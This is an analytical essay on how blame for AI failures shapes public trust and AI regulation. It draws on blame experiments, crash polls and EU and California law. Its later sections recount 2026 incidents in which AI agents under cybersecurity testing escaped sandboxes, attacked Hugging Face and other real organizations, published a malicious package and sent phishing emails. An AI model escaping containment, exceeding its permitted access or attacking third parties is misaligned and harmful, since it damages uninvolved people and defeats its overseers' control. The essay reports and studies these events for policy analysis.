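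The leniency toward algorithms may also be weaker for today's AI. Srinivasan and Abi found that people were harsher on a brand when its algorithm had human-like features, learned by itself, interacted with customers or did a subjective task. A conversational AI agent can have all four. Many people also evidently assume a human is responsible even when the company blames an algorithm. In the advertisement study, participants who read that an algorithm was responsible still largely believed a human at the retailer had caused the error (5.81 out of 7), only slightly less than those who read that managers were responsible (6.29).

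The two lines of research also lead to different advice about supervision. The American Marketing Association's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021), a summary of Srinivasan and Abi's work, advises companies to publicize technological supervision of their algorithms because this makes people respond less negatively to a failure. In Brooks's *Sorry, Siri*, Srinivasan adds that companies may be wiser not to publicize human supervision. Longoni and colleagues instead recommend that agencies emphasize human oversight. Both could be right, because promising human oversight makes a failure seem less likely beforehand but gives people someone to blame if one happens.

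### The missing comparison

All of these experiments compare a failing AI with a failing human. In the version of Longoni and colleagues' story where a person cut Tammy Dobbs's care, no algorithm was involved, so participants had no reason to think worse of algorithms. When a company blames a deployer, people still hear that an AI was involved. Amazon, for example, didn't deny that Kiro was used when the system was deleted.

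People who hear such an explanation could see the event as a human failure, and the experiments predict that this would do little damage to other AI systems. Or they could see it as an AI failure that a human allowed, and generalize from it almost as much as if the company had blamed the AI. The earlier finding that people often blame the human and the machine together supports the second possibility. In the experiments on automated cars, people did blame the machine less when a human had made a mistake. But less blame would protect other AI systems only if people generalize because they blame, and Longoni and colleagues found that they generalize because AI systems seem alike.

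A direct test would describe one incident, such as an AI agent deleting a customer database, and randomly vary the explanation. One group would read that an engineer had given the agent too much access, a second would read that the agent had ignored its instructions, and a third would get no explanation. All participants would then rate how worried they are about AI agents at other companies. If the reassurance argument is right, the first group should be less worried than both other groups. If it is less worried than only the second, blaming the engineer causes less worry than blaming the model but no less than giving no explanation.

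### Public opinion after two fatal car crashes

In May 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot hit a truck in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Two weeks after news of the crash broke on June 30, the consulting firm AlixPartners surveyed more than 1,500 Americans. Interest in self-driving had dropped by about three percentage points since a survey six weeks earlier, Lienert reported for Reuters. Awareness of the technology had risen by about ten points. The three-point drop in interest could be due to chance in surveys of this size.

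Other surveys also found little change. The Boston Consulting Group reported that 48% of Americans and 41% of Germans would try a fully self-driving car, slightly fewer than the year before. In China, the share rose from 75% to 81%. AAA, the American motoring association, found that 78% of drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car in early 2017, the same as a year earlier, according to Fortune (2017).

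A much larger change followed the second crash. On March 18, 2018, the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg while driving itself through Tempe, Arizona. AAA had found in December that 63% of drivers were too afraid to ride in a self-driving car. In April the figure was 73%, according to *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018). Among millennials it rose from 49% to 64%. Each survey included about 1,000 people, so a ten-point rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

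Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (2018) reported a similar shift in two polls of about 2,200 adults. The share who thought self-driving cars were less safe than human drivers rose from 36% in January to 50% around the start of April.

Fear of self-driving cars rose after the Tempe crash even though people had a human to blame. Within days, police released a video that showed the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over, looking down just before the impact. The rise in fear counts against a strong version of the reassurance argument, in which a culpable human keeps people's trust in the technology intact. A weaker version, in which a culpable human only limits the loss of trust, could still be true, because fear might have risen even more if no human had been at the wheel.

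The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, later blamed people in both crashes but also faulted the technology or the company. In 2017 it found that the truck driver in Florida had failed to yield and that the Tesla's driver had relied too heavily on Autopilot, whose design had allowed him to stop paying attention for long periods. In November 2019 it found that the probable cause of Herzberg's death was the Uber safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also faulted Uber for poor supervision of its safety drivers and an inadequate safety culture.

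These findings divide responsibility much as the oversight argument would. But the finding on Uber came about 19 months after AAA's April survey, so it can't have influenced the answers. Respondents were reacting to a death, a video and early news reports.

### Why the polls can't isolate the effect of blame

The two crashes differed in more than who was to blame. The first killed a driver who had chosen to use Autopilot, while the second killed a pedestrian who had made no such choice. Autopilot was a driver-assistance system, whereas Uber was testing a car meant to drive itself. Either difference could explain why the second crash frightened more people, even if people had assigned the human the same share of blame in both.

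Five days after the death in Tempe, a Tesla using Autopilot crashed into a highway median in California and killed its driver. By the time of Morning Consult's second poll, 60% of adults had heard at least some news about the Uber crash and 40% had heard about the Tesla crash. Amitai Bin-Nun, who worked for a group that supports self-driving cars, told Morning Consult that the public often "lumped together" such accidents. Longoni and colleagues' experiments would predict this, but it means the polls can't separate reactions to a test car with a professional safety driver from reactions to a private car with driver assistance.

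Uber also stopped its tests in four cities, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state. People may have taken these reactions as a sign that the technology was dangerous, whatever they thought of the safety driver.

AAA's measure of fear has moved by more than ten points at other times. The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*, and those for 2024 and 2025 from F&I Magazine's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

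| AAA survey | Drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car |
|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 78% |
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| January 2025 | 61% |

Fear fell by 15 points during 2017 and rose by 13 between 2022 and 2023, both larger changes than the one after Tempe. CarList called the reasons for the later rise "complex and controversial". If fear can change this much without a crash as prominent as Tempe's, some of the rise in 2018 may have had other causes. Puma reported in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* that fear had declined again by 2025, but only 13% of drivers said they would trust a self-driving car, up from 9% a year earlier.

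Riding in driverless cars could also change opinions between polls. In a survey reported in Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026), 83% of people who had taken a driverless taxi said the ride had improved their view of the technology. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) found that 40% of people who had ridden in one would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of people who hadn't. Some of that gap probably exists because nervous people avoid driverless cars. Overall, 71% of Americans told Pew in February 2026 that they would be uncomfortable in one.

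Pollsters could separate the effect of blame from these other influences by giving randomly chosen respondents accounts of the same crash that differ in whom they blame. Even two polls taken just before and just after investigators publish their findings would be more useful than surveys months apart, because less else would change between them.

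## Does blaming people build support for rules, and for which rules?

The oversight argument works only if enough of the people who blame an engineer for an AI failure then want a law and aren't satisfied once the company retrains the engineer.

### The case for regulating deployment

The best foundation for the oversight argument comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024, they argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying the context in which people will use it.

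One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. A phishing email can look exactly like a work email about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the web page or attachment, which isn't available to the model when it writes the email, so a developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. This is why they want most defenses against misuse to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

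If safety depends on context, tests on a model before release will miss many dangers, because the testers can't know where it will be deployed. A deployment failure then gives lawmakers a reason to regulate deployment, since no test of the model could have revealed that one company would set a permission wrongly.

But the essay supports this conclusion less directly than its title suggests. It is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies "less strongly" to accidents. They also set aside harm from relying on a flawed model for medical or legal advice, where they think studying the model makes sense. The deployer is also only one part of the context, since the company that scans incoming emails for phishing links usually has nothing to do with the model that wrote the emails. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that developers have a moral duty to bear some of the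 costs of harmful uses, so a reader could accept the whole essay without thinking that deployers deserve most of the blame.

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hoffmann (2025) gives more attention to accidents. She reviewed more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database and identified six ways AI leads to harm. In three, someone causes harm on purpose by designing a harmful system, misusing a harmless one or attacking an AI system. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and what she calls integration harm, in which a system works as intended but does damage because of where an organization has deployed it.

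Thousands of immigrants lost their UK visas because of a failure of oversight. The testing company ETS used voice recognition software to catch people who had sent someone else to take an English test for them. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious, and the company should have realized that something was wrong. ETS required two employees to agree before it invalidated a test, yet they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. Hoffmann suspects they trusted the software too much and anchored their judgments on its output.

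Her example of integration harm is ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, which the Chicago police introduced in 2016. It led to about 70 dispatches a day. Officers then took longer to respond to 911 calls and were less likely to make an arrest. A test of how accurately the system recognizes gunshots could not have predicted this, because the harm came from the dispatches taking officers away from other work.

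Hoffmann concludes that lawmakers will miss much of the harm if they regulate AI by its capabilities, which they often estimate from the computing power used in training. Many of her cases involve simple, single-purpose systems. Yet when she classified a random sample of 200 incidents, AI failures were by far the most common mechanism, accounting for 89. Hoffmann reads this as a sign that organizations keep deploying AI for jobs it can't yet do reliably, which puts some of the blame on deployers. People who blame the model could also cite the 89 cases, so the result could justify either stricter tests for developers or stricter limits on deployers.

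Investigating a human mistake can also lead back to the developer. Hoffmann describes an inquiry by the US road safety regulator into crashes of cars with driver-assistance systems. The drivers had failed to take over in time, but in many cases the car had handed back control less than a second before impact. The regulator partly blamed the manufacturers' design choices for drivers' inattention. People who first blame drivers could come to support rules for car makers, provided somebody investigates and the public is still paying attention.

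Past incidents reveal little about models more capable than today's, which weakens a case built on them. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, use "downstream" for the safety of a system in a particular setting, such as a self-driving car on certain kinds of road, and "upstream" for dangers that don't depend on one setting, such as a model's ability to evade human control. A hospital and a bank could each follow good rules for their own settings and still be unable to cope with a model that evades control. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, complained that many proposals for regulating advanced AI don't address the technical and strategic difficulty of building it safely.

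*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the place of deployment. This middle position fits Hoffmann's cases better than either extreme. It also limits the oversight argument, since a deployment failure is then a reason to add rules on deployment but not to drop rules on models.

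### Why people may settle for a smaller fix

Even if there is a good argument for regulation, the public may not make it. In experiments reported in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar studied how television news affects whom viewers hold responsible for social problems. Some participants watched "episodic" reports about a single event or person, such as one family living in poverty, while others watched "thematic" reports about trends and government policy on the same problem. Viewers of episodic reports were more likely to hold individuals responsible, and viewers of thematic reports were more likely to hold society or the government responsible. The effect varied by issue.

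Most news about AI failures is episodic, since each story covers one incident at one company. If Iyengar's finding applies to these stories, readers will tend to blame the person closest to the event rather than think about the rules. A report on how many companies let agents change live systems without a second approval would be more likely to make them think of regulation. But the finding may not carry over well, because Iyengar studied problems such as poverty and crime, in which viewers had no machine to blame. A single vivid episode can also be enough to produce demands for a law, as the Westfield deepfakes did.

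The behavioral scientists Chater and Loewenstein (2023), in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, make a similar distinction between types of solution. In the i-frame, a problem comes from individuals' decisions, so the solution is to help or persuade them to decide better. In the s-frame, the problem comes from the system in which they decide. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Do leaders too often blame you* (2022) illustrates the difference with late tax payments in Britain. An official using the i-frame tries to persuade a taxpayer to pay on time, while one using the s-frame might simplify the tax code or have taxes filed automatically.

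Chater and Loewenstein had spent much of their careers on solutions aimed at individuals and came to think this was a mistake. According to *The i-frame and the s-frame*, the results were "disappointingly modest", and the greater harm was that researchers learned to see policy problems as individual ones. A commentator who had worked in the field for more than a decade disagreed, replying that its aim had always been to improve existing policies with behavioral science, not to replace them.

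Retraining an engineer after an AI failure is an individual-level (i-frame) response, while requiring every company to have a second person approve an agent's access is a system-level (s-frame) response. A company that blames "user error" encourages the i-frame. Blaming management is harder to classify, because people who do so could want to replace one reckless executive or change the law for all executives.

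The first response may reduce demand for the second, which would weaken the oversight argument. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found this kind of effect in climate policy when they studied nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. They recount in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* that in 2017 the economist Richard Thaler, who helped make nudges popular, pointed out that critics who said nudges displaced stronger policies could cite only a newspaper opinion piece. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein ran six experiments to test the critics' claim.

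In most versions, participants imagined that they were policymakers considering a carbon tax of $40 per ton. Some could only accept or reject the tax. Others could also choose a nudge, either with the tax or instead of it, that would put households on a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. In later experiments, everyone considered both policies, but the order varied. The table shows the share who supported the tax.

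| Experiment | Tax alone or first | Nudge also available or first |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, green energy nudge | 70% | 55% |
| Tax described as costly, green energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| Tax described as costly, retirement savings nudge | 44% | 44% |
| Order varied, general sample | 61% | 43% |
| Order varied, public policy graduates | 76% | 59% |

The retirement nudge did not reduce support for the tax, which suggests that people weren't simply reluctant to choose two policies at once. Support fell only when the nudge addressed the same problem as the tax. This happened even among public policy graduates, more than half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced policy. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

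The size of the effect varied. In a repeat of the first experiment with 800 new participants, support fell only from 72% to 63%, and from 46% to 38% when the researchers emphasized the tax's costs. Neither drop was statistically significant. But the effect was in the same direction in all six experiments, and combining the environmental ones gave a small to medium effect (d = 0.30). In earlier research that wasn't about nudges, Seth Werfel also found that reminding people of what they had already done to save energy made them less supportive of government action on climate change.

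In the last experiment, two messages prevented the effect. Support for the tax was 70% when participants considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. Among those who considered the nudge first, support was 72% if they learned that the nudge would do little about total emissions, and 73% if they learned that the government could use the tax revenue to lower other taxes. Neither message reduced support for the nudge.

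A company's promise to retrain its staff could work like the nudge, by making the problem seem to have a cheap solution already. If so, journalists and regulators could limit the effect by pointing out that one company's training doesn't fix the problem at other companies. But the comparison is imperfect, because participants would have paid the carbon tax themselves and so had reason to look for an alternative, whereas a rule on AI agents would mostly cost companies money. The nudge was also a government policy, and people may put less trust in a promise from the company that just caused an outage. Most importantly, the experiments varied which solutions were available but never whom participants blamed. They show that a small fix can displace a large one, but not that blaming a person leads people to prefer the small fix.

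### What people want from AI regulation

Support for regulating AI is already high, so a company's explanation would have to overcome a strong preference. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Participants repeatedly chose between two proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal had one of two goals (protecting people from AI harms or promoting innovation), came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. They varied these features at random to measure how much each one affected people's choices.

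Participants chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They also preferred governments to technology firms and international rules to national ones, but these gaps were each only about a quarter as large. On a seven-point scale of support, even the less popular options scored above the midpoint.

In the workplace, however, participants had no clear preference between rules written by governments and rules written by technology firms. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest this is because firms are the main operators of AI there. If people think those who run AI should also set its rules, a deployment failure may lead them to ask for better company policies instead of a law. This is only a possibility, because the private option in the study was regulation by technology firms, not by the employers who use AI.

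Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analyzed answers from 1,099 American adults to an older survey on much tougher policies. The survey, from mid-2023, measured support for slowing AI development and banning certain kinds of advanced AI, such as general AI smarter than humans. It also asked how likely AI was to harm the participant, other Americans and future generations, or to cause human extinction.

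The table shows how strongly each attitude predicted support for the two policies, after accounting for the other attitudes and characteristics such as age and income. The numbers are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. A value of 0.49 for perceived risk means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk tended to score about half a standard deviation higher on support for the policy.

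| Attitude | Slowing development | Banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk from AI | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government on AI | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk was the best predictor by a wide margin. Lundgren and Tallberg likewise found that people who considered AI riskier supported regulation more. If blaming a deployer makes people think AI itself is less dangerous, these results suggest that support for restrictions on development would fall, as the reassurance argument predicts. Distrust of companies seems less likely to offset that fall. It only weakly predicted support for slowing development in Bullock and colleagues' survey, and Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation.

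However, neither study can show how blame affects these attitudes. Bullock and colleagues measured everything in one survey and say that they could not test causes. People who already want to ban advanced AI may describe it as risky to justify their view. Lundgren and Tallberg ran an experiment, but they varied the proposals and told participants nothing about why an AI system had failed. They also did not separate duties for developers from duties for deployers. "Strengthening people's safety" could mean testing a model before release or training the staff who use it. Bullock and colleagues asked only about limits on development, so someone who wanted strict rules for hospitals and banks but no limits on research would have looked like an opponent of regulation.

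### How the law divides duties

Lawmakers can regulate both the developer and the deployer of an AI system, as the EU AI Act does for systems it classes as high-risk. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must manage the system's risks, test its accuracy, write instructions and design it so that people can oversee it. The developer must plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use.

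A deployer must follow the system's instructions, monitor how it performs, and assign trained and competent people to oversee it. A deployer that has reason to think the system is dangerous must stop using it and tell the developer. Before using a high-risk system, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must also assess how it could affect people's rights. Hoffmann recommends such assessments to catch integration harm, since they look at a particular use and can involve the people it affects.

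The EU has postponed most of these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July moved them to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date is for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage, and the later one is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. Someone persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor would probably have started with high-risk deployment, but the EU started with the models and left most of the deployment rules until later.

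California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their approach to catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier criticized policymakers for choosing the same threshold "rather arbitrarily".

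People who blame an AI failure on a careless hospital or bank have little reason to support a law like California's, because it would not have changed what the hospital or bank did. Blaming the model gives people more reason to support the law, but only if the model is large enough for the law to cover.

### A triage model used on the wrong patients

Which rules people support can depend on whom they blame. Suppose a hospital buys a model that ranks adult emergency patients by how urgently they need care. The developer tested the model only on adults and stated this clearly in the instructions. During a busy winter, managers start using it for children as well. It ranks a six-year-old with a serious infection as non-urgent. A nurse accepts the ranking, and the child waits for hours and suffers permanent harm.

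All three of Hoffmann's unintentional mechanisms could apply. The model made an error, the nurse failed to catch it, and the managers had given a children's ward a tool made for adults. Each explanation is true, and each supports a different rule.

| Who or what people blame | Rule they might support | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse | Training and a second check of low rankings | Managers can still use the model on patients it wasn't tested on |
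| The managers | Outside approval and a risk assessment before any new use | The model may fail the adults it was made for |
| The developer's product design | A block on entering patients under 18 | Hospitals can use a general chatbot for triage instead |
| The model | Independent tests on many kinds of patients before sale | Nurses may accept errors from a model that passed its tests |

Blaming the nurse changes the least, since the hospital can respond with a training course. Under the EU AI Act, though, the hospital could also be held responsible for the nurse's mistake, because it must assign people with the training and authority to oversee a high-risk system. If one nurse had 40 patients and a manager who complained about delays, a second check would probably become a formality.

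The managers are the most likely target under the Act because they ignored the instructions. An investigator could also ask the developer why its software accepted a six-year-old patient. A short-staffed hospital might foreseeably try an adult tool on children, and a simple age limit would have prevented that. If the hospital had instead turned a general chatbot into a triage system, the Act could treat the hospital as the provider and give it the developer's duties too. It is less clear whether using an existing triage model on children changes the model enough to have the same effect.

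California's law would help little here. The triage model is probably too small to be covered, and even a much larger one would be unlikely to cause what the law calls a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. On the other hand, a country could adopt every rule in the table and still have no way to detect a general-purpose model that evades its developer's control before any hospital buys it.

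Blaming the managers could also hide a fault in the model. Suppose it also underrates the same infection in adults. If everyone agrees that the hospital should never have used the model on children, the obvious remedy is to use it only on adults, and the hospital may see no need to check how it ranks them. Adults would then keep waiting too long because of a fault that the child's case could have revealed. An investigator could find the fault by rerunning the model on the records of adults who turned out to have the infection, but someone would first have to suspect the model as well as the managers.

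## How was blame argued over after the AI agent breaches of 2026?

The triage case is invented, but in the summer of 2026 several AI companies had to explain real failures. AI agents being tested had broken into the computers of organizations not involved in the tests. Many commentators blamed people instead of the models, but they disagreed about whether governments should do more as a result.

### The breaches

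In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and the other was an internal research model. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and relied on an isolated sandbox to keep them off the internet. The models escaped the sandbox and attacked OpenAI's own research systems and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI called their actions an unintended byproduct of trying to solve the test.

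About 1,200 agents exchanged about 70,000 messages during the tests, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI came forward on July 21.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, and it reported the results on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its Claude models had been doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organization's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an Israeli security company that had built the test environments. The models gained access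 to the systems of three real organizations. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data, and another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that OpenAI and Meta also had models that attacked real targets during Irregular's tests. Bloomberg later reported the same of Google.

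In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to Martin, the model posed as people it had invented, sent phishing emails to software developers and slipped harmful code into a real project.

More reports followed over the next two months. By late September, OpenAI's systems had breached or tried to breach organizations, or misbehaved in other ways, in about a dozen known incidents, according to the New York Times article *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026).

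### Who deploys a model during a test?

A company that tests an agent acts as its deployer, because it sets the agent's permissions and supervises it. OpenAI was therefore both developer and deployer when its agents attacked Hugging Face, as Amazon was with Kiro. In Irregular's tests, Irregular and Anthropic shared the deployer's role. Irregular built the environments, while Anthropic wrote the instructions and could have watched the models. Anthropic acknowledged that either company could have checked for internet access beforehand, monitored the tests live or read the records more thoroughly afterward.

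Unlike a careless hospital or bank, these deployers had turned off safeguards on purpose, for testing. Anthropic said the protections on its public products would have blocked the behavior, which could reassure Claude customers. But companies run such tests because they don't yet know what a new model can do, so a failure during testing is also a sign that the next product may be harder to control.

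When one company both develops and deploys a model, "human error" could mean that someone left a network connection open or that someone trained the model in a way that made it reckless. The first explanation blames the company as deployer, but the second blames it for how the model behaves, so someone who accepts the second has no reason to worry less about models.

### "Rogue" models and wrong settings

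In its first announcement, OpenAI said two of its most capable models were responsible for the attack. News outlets turned this into a story about machines out of control, as in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). Some critics thought the company benefited from this version. In Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, a commentator named Klingebiel paraphrased OpenAI's message as "it went rogue, so it’s not us to blame, it’s the model". He suspected the wording might also make people less clear about what AI can do.

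Others went further and called the incident a marketing stunt by OpenAI to show off a powerful model. Platformer, a technology newsletter, called this ridiculous, since the company had lost control of its models, failed to notice for several days and ended up dealing with law enforcement. Still, the suspicion shows that when an AI company blames its own model, some people will take it as an excuse and others as an advertisement.

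Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objected that the word "rogue" attributes human qualities to software and obscures more important issues. Newport, a computer scientist and technology writer, argued that the agents had done exactly what the test required, so the real problem was OpenAI's "sloppiness". The security company Bitdefender also said the AIs weren't at fault and wanted OpenAI held accountable for failing to isolate its test. Researchers who spoke to Scientific American also thought OpenAI had isolated and monitored the agents poorly, though one of them, Joshua Saxe, said he didn't know the details of the setup.

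It is unclear how much the word "rogue" matters to the public, since Hou and colleagues found that similar wording in general articles about AI had little effect on whom people held responsible.

Irregular gave the clearest example of blaming the deployer. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told an audience in London that human error and time pressure at his company had caused the incidents in its tests. Bloomberg reported that he blamed a configuration issue, not models subverting safeguards, and said the fix had been "very straightforward" and took less than a day. He also said the chance of human extinction by the end of the decade was very close to zero. Someone who believed all of this would have little reason to worry about the models.

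Coombs's theory would predict that admitting human error seriously harms a testing company. But Irregular's customers are AI developers, and blaming the test environment protects the reputation of their models. This may have made the admission less damaging to Irregular, although Lahav may also simply have believed the explanation.

Irregular had earlier told Martin that its incidents involved neither an escape from a sandbox nor "a sophisticated cyber action". Martin pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the "extensive lengths" to which one model had gone. He also distinguished Irregular's incidents, in which someone had left internet access open, from the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents did escape. Lahav's explanation therefore fits Irregular's incidents better than the Hugging Face attack, which received the most attention.

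### The same blame, different politics

In September the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine about threats to humanity, published an article titled "The Hugging Face Hack Wasn't What It Was Cracked Up to Be". According to Townhall, a conservative American news site, its central conclusion was that the incident was chiefly a human failure. Engineers had disabled safeguards to encourage the models to persist with difficult tasks, and about 93% of the activity involved tasks that no AI model had solved before. According to Townhall, the engineers also knew that a model was exploiting a weakness in an internal system and let it continue. The 1,200 agents were mostly one model run many times.

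Townhall used the article to criticize Congress and the media for gravitating toward "expanding government authority" and treating AI as an apocalyptic force instead of asking why the people in charge had let the breach happen. It wanted those people held accountable, and it reproduced a social media post calling for lawsuits against AI companies. Its position is therefore closer to punishing carelessness under existing law than to denying that anything is wrong. It still follows the reassurance argument, because it blames human judgment, calls AI a tool and opposes new government powers over it.

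Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, reached a very different conclusion from nearly the same diagnosis. They cite Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety is not a property of a model, and treat the attack as a set of conventional safeguard failures for which the law can hold a company responsible. In their view, a model's outputs result from human decisions, and OpenAI's managers set both the goals and the limits. They warn that investigators who begin by asking why the model behaved as it did "risk building the company’s defense for it", because the company can then present the incident as new and unforeseeable.

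The economist Kenneth Rogoff, in *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine*, also blamed human error and hubris. He compared the breach to the suspected but unproven leak of Covid-19 from a laboratory, and worried that AI can turn small human mistakes into catastrophes. In this argument, human carelessness makes AI more frightening, because people will keep making mistakes as the systems become more powerful.

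Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a research nonprofit, told Frenkel and colleagues that OpenAI seemed to have had both "very bad security" and sloppy training that gave its models a tendency to behave this way. He complained in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that a corner store faces more safety bureaucracy to sell a hot sandwich than OpenAI does to run thousands of agents.

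| Who | What they mainly blamed | What they wanted or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lahav | Wrong settings in the test environment | A quick technical fix |
| Townhall | Engineers who disabled safeguards and let the test continue | Accountability for those people, not wider government authority |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Management decisions and weak safeguards | Investigations that hold the company responsible |
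| Rogoff | Human error and hubris during a race with China | More caution about powerful AI |
| Kokotajlo | Poor security and careless training | Oversight and licensing |

The first four all blame people, so blame alone can't explain why they disagree about policy. They differ over whether the mistake could easily happen again, whether existing law is enough and how much damage the next mistake could do. They may also have chosen an explanation that suited what they already believed. A story about careless engineers could be useful both to a conservative site that distrusts government and to researchers who want to hold companies accountable. Their disagreement doesn't show how blaming people affects readers who have no firm view yet.

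### What OpenAI's staff knew

The best evidence for blaming people is the order of events at OpenAI. Nguyen and colleagues pieced together this 64-day timeline largely from OpenAI's own disclosures.

| Date | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | An agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | Let the agents keep running |
| June 27 | An alert about suspicious activity in the research environment | Advised that the test didn't need to stop |
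| July 5 | An alert showing that agents had gained administrator powers over an internal system | Made partial fixes, then resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 10–13 | The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had not yet traced to its models | Nothing in response to the attack |
| July 19–20 | A further alert, then confirmation that its models were involved | Shut down the research models on July 23 |
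| July 29 | One remaining version of a model still active | Ended the episode |

OpenAI's staff had three warnings before the attack. The warnings may have had innocent explanations at the time. In June, for example, researchers traced the alert to an experimental evaluation. But by July 5 staff knew that agents had taken over part of an internal system, and two days later staff let the work resume.

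People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the agents' attack on Hugging Face only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). The two accounts are consistent if staff knew about the earlier misbehavior inside OpenAI but didn't learn of the attack on another company until it was over. The accounts therefore don't show that staff watched the attack and chose not to intervene. Townhall's summary doesn't distinguish between these stages.

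The blame also seems to extend well beyond the engineers who handled the alerts. Frenkel and colleagues reported that, months before the breach, two employees emailed executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and according to the employees, they added no security measures. If that account is right, blaming the engineer who dismissed an alert would repeat the pattern Elish describes, in which the person closest to the accident takes the blame for decisions made higher up.

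Outsiders still know little about these decisions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed independent account of the incident. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. As The Indian Express reported, OpenAI limited the inquiry to the week in which the agents attacked Hugging Face and gave the investigators only a few days in its offices.

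That scope affects the argument about blame, because investigators who study only the week of the attack will learn more about what the agents did than about why managers ignored the warnings in May and June. Nguyen and colleagues note that METR did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation had worked. OpenAI's technical report covers the longer period, but in less depth. Even an honest and careful inquiry can therefore push public attention toward the model, because the investigators had the agents' messages but not the executives' emails.

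### What the Claude models did when the target was real

Irregular's tests offer a better chance to separate the model's contribution from the deployer's, because Anthropic examined many records and then experimented with them. Its first review covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. That fraction doesn't show how often a model would attack a real target if it found one, because the total includes runs in which the model had no such opportunity.

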